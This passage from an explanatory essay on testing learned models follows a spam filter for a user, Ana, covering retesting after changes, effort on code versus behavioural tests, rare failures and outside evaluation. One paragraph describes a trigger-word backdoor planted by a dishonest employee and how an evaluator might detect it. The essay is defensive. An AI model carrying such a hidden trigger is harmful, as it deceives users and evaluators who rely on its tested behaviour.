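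The two-word filter would pass the tests of the training code. But if its true error rate is 12 percent, as the held-out messages suggested, it has only about a one in 2,000 chance of classifying 59 messages without a mistake. The plan would therefore very probably, and correctly, stop the company from making its claim.

A change to the system invalidates some of the evidence and leaves the rest intact.

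| What changes | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The training code | Repeat the tests of that code, then retrain on the same messages. If the stored numbers come out the same, the results for the model still hold. Otherwise, repeat the phone comparison and both model tests. |
| The training data, for instance because Ana refiles a message | Check the new labels, retrain, and repeat the phone comparison and both model tests. The tests of the training code still hold. |
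| The type of model, for instance because the company adds words | Repeat everything except the checks of the data, and repeat the month of notes if messages now land in different folders. |
| The phone's software | Repeat the phone comparison and the test of the manager rule. |
| Ana's life, for instance because she changes jobs | Compare the training messages with her new mail, then repeat the label check, the model tests and the month of notes. Update the manager's address too. |

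In the last row, nobody has touched the software, and most of the evidence about behaviour has still expired.

Ana refiles messages often, and she won't judge 73 messages every time. The company can run the old and new filters on the same month of mail, about 600 messages, and show her only those the two file differently. After her fourth correction, for example, only messages containing both words change folder. If there are three of those, she judges three messages and knows exactly how many mistakes the new filter has gained or lost on that month's mail. This doesn't measure the mistakes both filters make, so she should still judge a fresh random sample occasionally.

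### How much effort the code deserves

Some developers would spend very little time testing the code, since a bug that never changes an answer harms nobody. Many of the bugs that Leotta and colleagues planted left accuracy unchanged. A test on Ana's real mail checks the training code, the data and the phone together. If the filter does well there, she has little reason to care whether someone has also proved a theorem about it. The company's engineers might help her more by reading the messages it got wrong.

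That is convincing for one model with one user, but suppose the company has 100,000 customers and trains a separate filter for each. Asking every customer to judge 59 messages would take 5.9 million judgements, and the company would need more after each round of retraining. The same code tests cover all the filters. If a bug ruined one mailbox in 1,000, it would affect about 100 customers, but a careful test of 50 mailboxes would have a 95 percent chance of including none of theirs. Bugs like this are plausible, because a few of those planted bugs did serious damage on just one data set.

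The rule for tools in ISO 26262 suggests a reasonable way to divide the effort, based on how likely later steps are to catch a mistake. The code that scores the behavioural tests should come first, since usually nothing checks its results. Chen's faulty scoring, for example, inflated every agent's success rate. Code that trains or runs many models should come next. The training code for a single model can wait, as long as people test the model thoroughly on the inputs it will receive in use, and again whenever it changes.

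### Rare and severe failures

Behavioural tests are weakest when failures are rare and catastrophic. Aviation regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. For ordinary aircraft software, regulators rely instead on evidence about how people wrote and reviewed it. EASA's caution about the top two grades reflects how hard it is to find equivalent evidence for learned models.

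Random sampling is a poor way to look for rare failures. Testers can search for them deliberately, by simulating thousands of pedestrians with ladders or by having one model invent traps for another, and may find failures that a billion ordinary hours would not. Evidence about the code, by contrast, wouldn't have helped with the ladder. These are good reasons to do more behavioural testing. But a deliberate search that finds nothing doesn't yield a failure rate, because nobody knows what share of the dangerous situations it covered.

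For severe failures, it is therefore better not to rely on the model alone. Suppose the filter hides one urgent message in 1,000, and the company adds a rule that shows Ana a notification for any message containing words like "hospital" or "urgent". If the rule misses one urgent message in 100, and its misses are independent of the filter's, both fail on one in 100,000. The company could support the two individual failure rates with a few thousand tests, but independence is harder to establish. The filter and the rule could both miss an urgent message in Portuguese from Ana's cousin, and if most of the filter's failures were of that kind, the rule would hardly help.

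### Judging a model from outside

An outside evaluator can often use a model without seeing how the company made it. This access is enough to prove that a failure can happen, to estimate how often it happens in a sample the evaluator has chosen, and to compare models on the same tests. Users get the model in the same form, so these results are directly relevant to them. An outside evaluator also has less reason than the company to want the model to pass.

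Access to the training code would add less than people might expect. The spam filter's problem, for example, was visible in the students' messages but not in the code. The model itself can be more revealing still. If a dishonest employee had trained the filter to let through any message containing the word "quincunx", an evaluator with 300 random messages would almost certainly miss it, but someone with the list of stored words could see it immediately. (Large networks have no such list, so there the training data would be the better place to look.)

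But without the code, an evaluator can't tell whether a failure comes from a bug or from the data, or whether the next version is likely to have the same problem. With the code, data, settings and seed for Ana's filter, the evaluator could retrain it in a second and check that the six numbers match. For a model like BLOOM, retraining would take hundreds of GPUs several months, so the evaluator would have to rely on the company's records and perhaps repeat a few training steps.

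An evaluator without any of this should also ask the company whether training included anything like the tests, and how to identify the tested version. If the company can replace the model without telling anyone, the evaluator's report may describe a model that customers no longer use.
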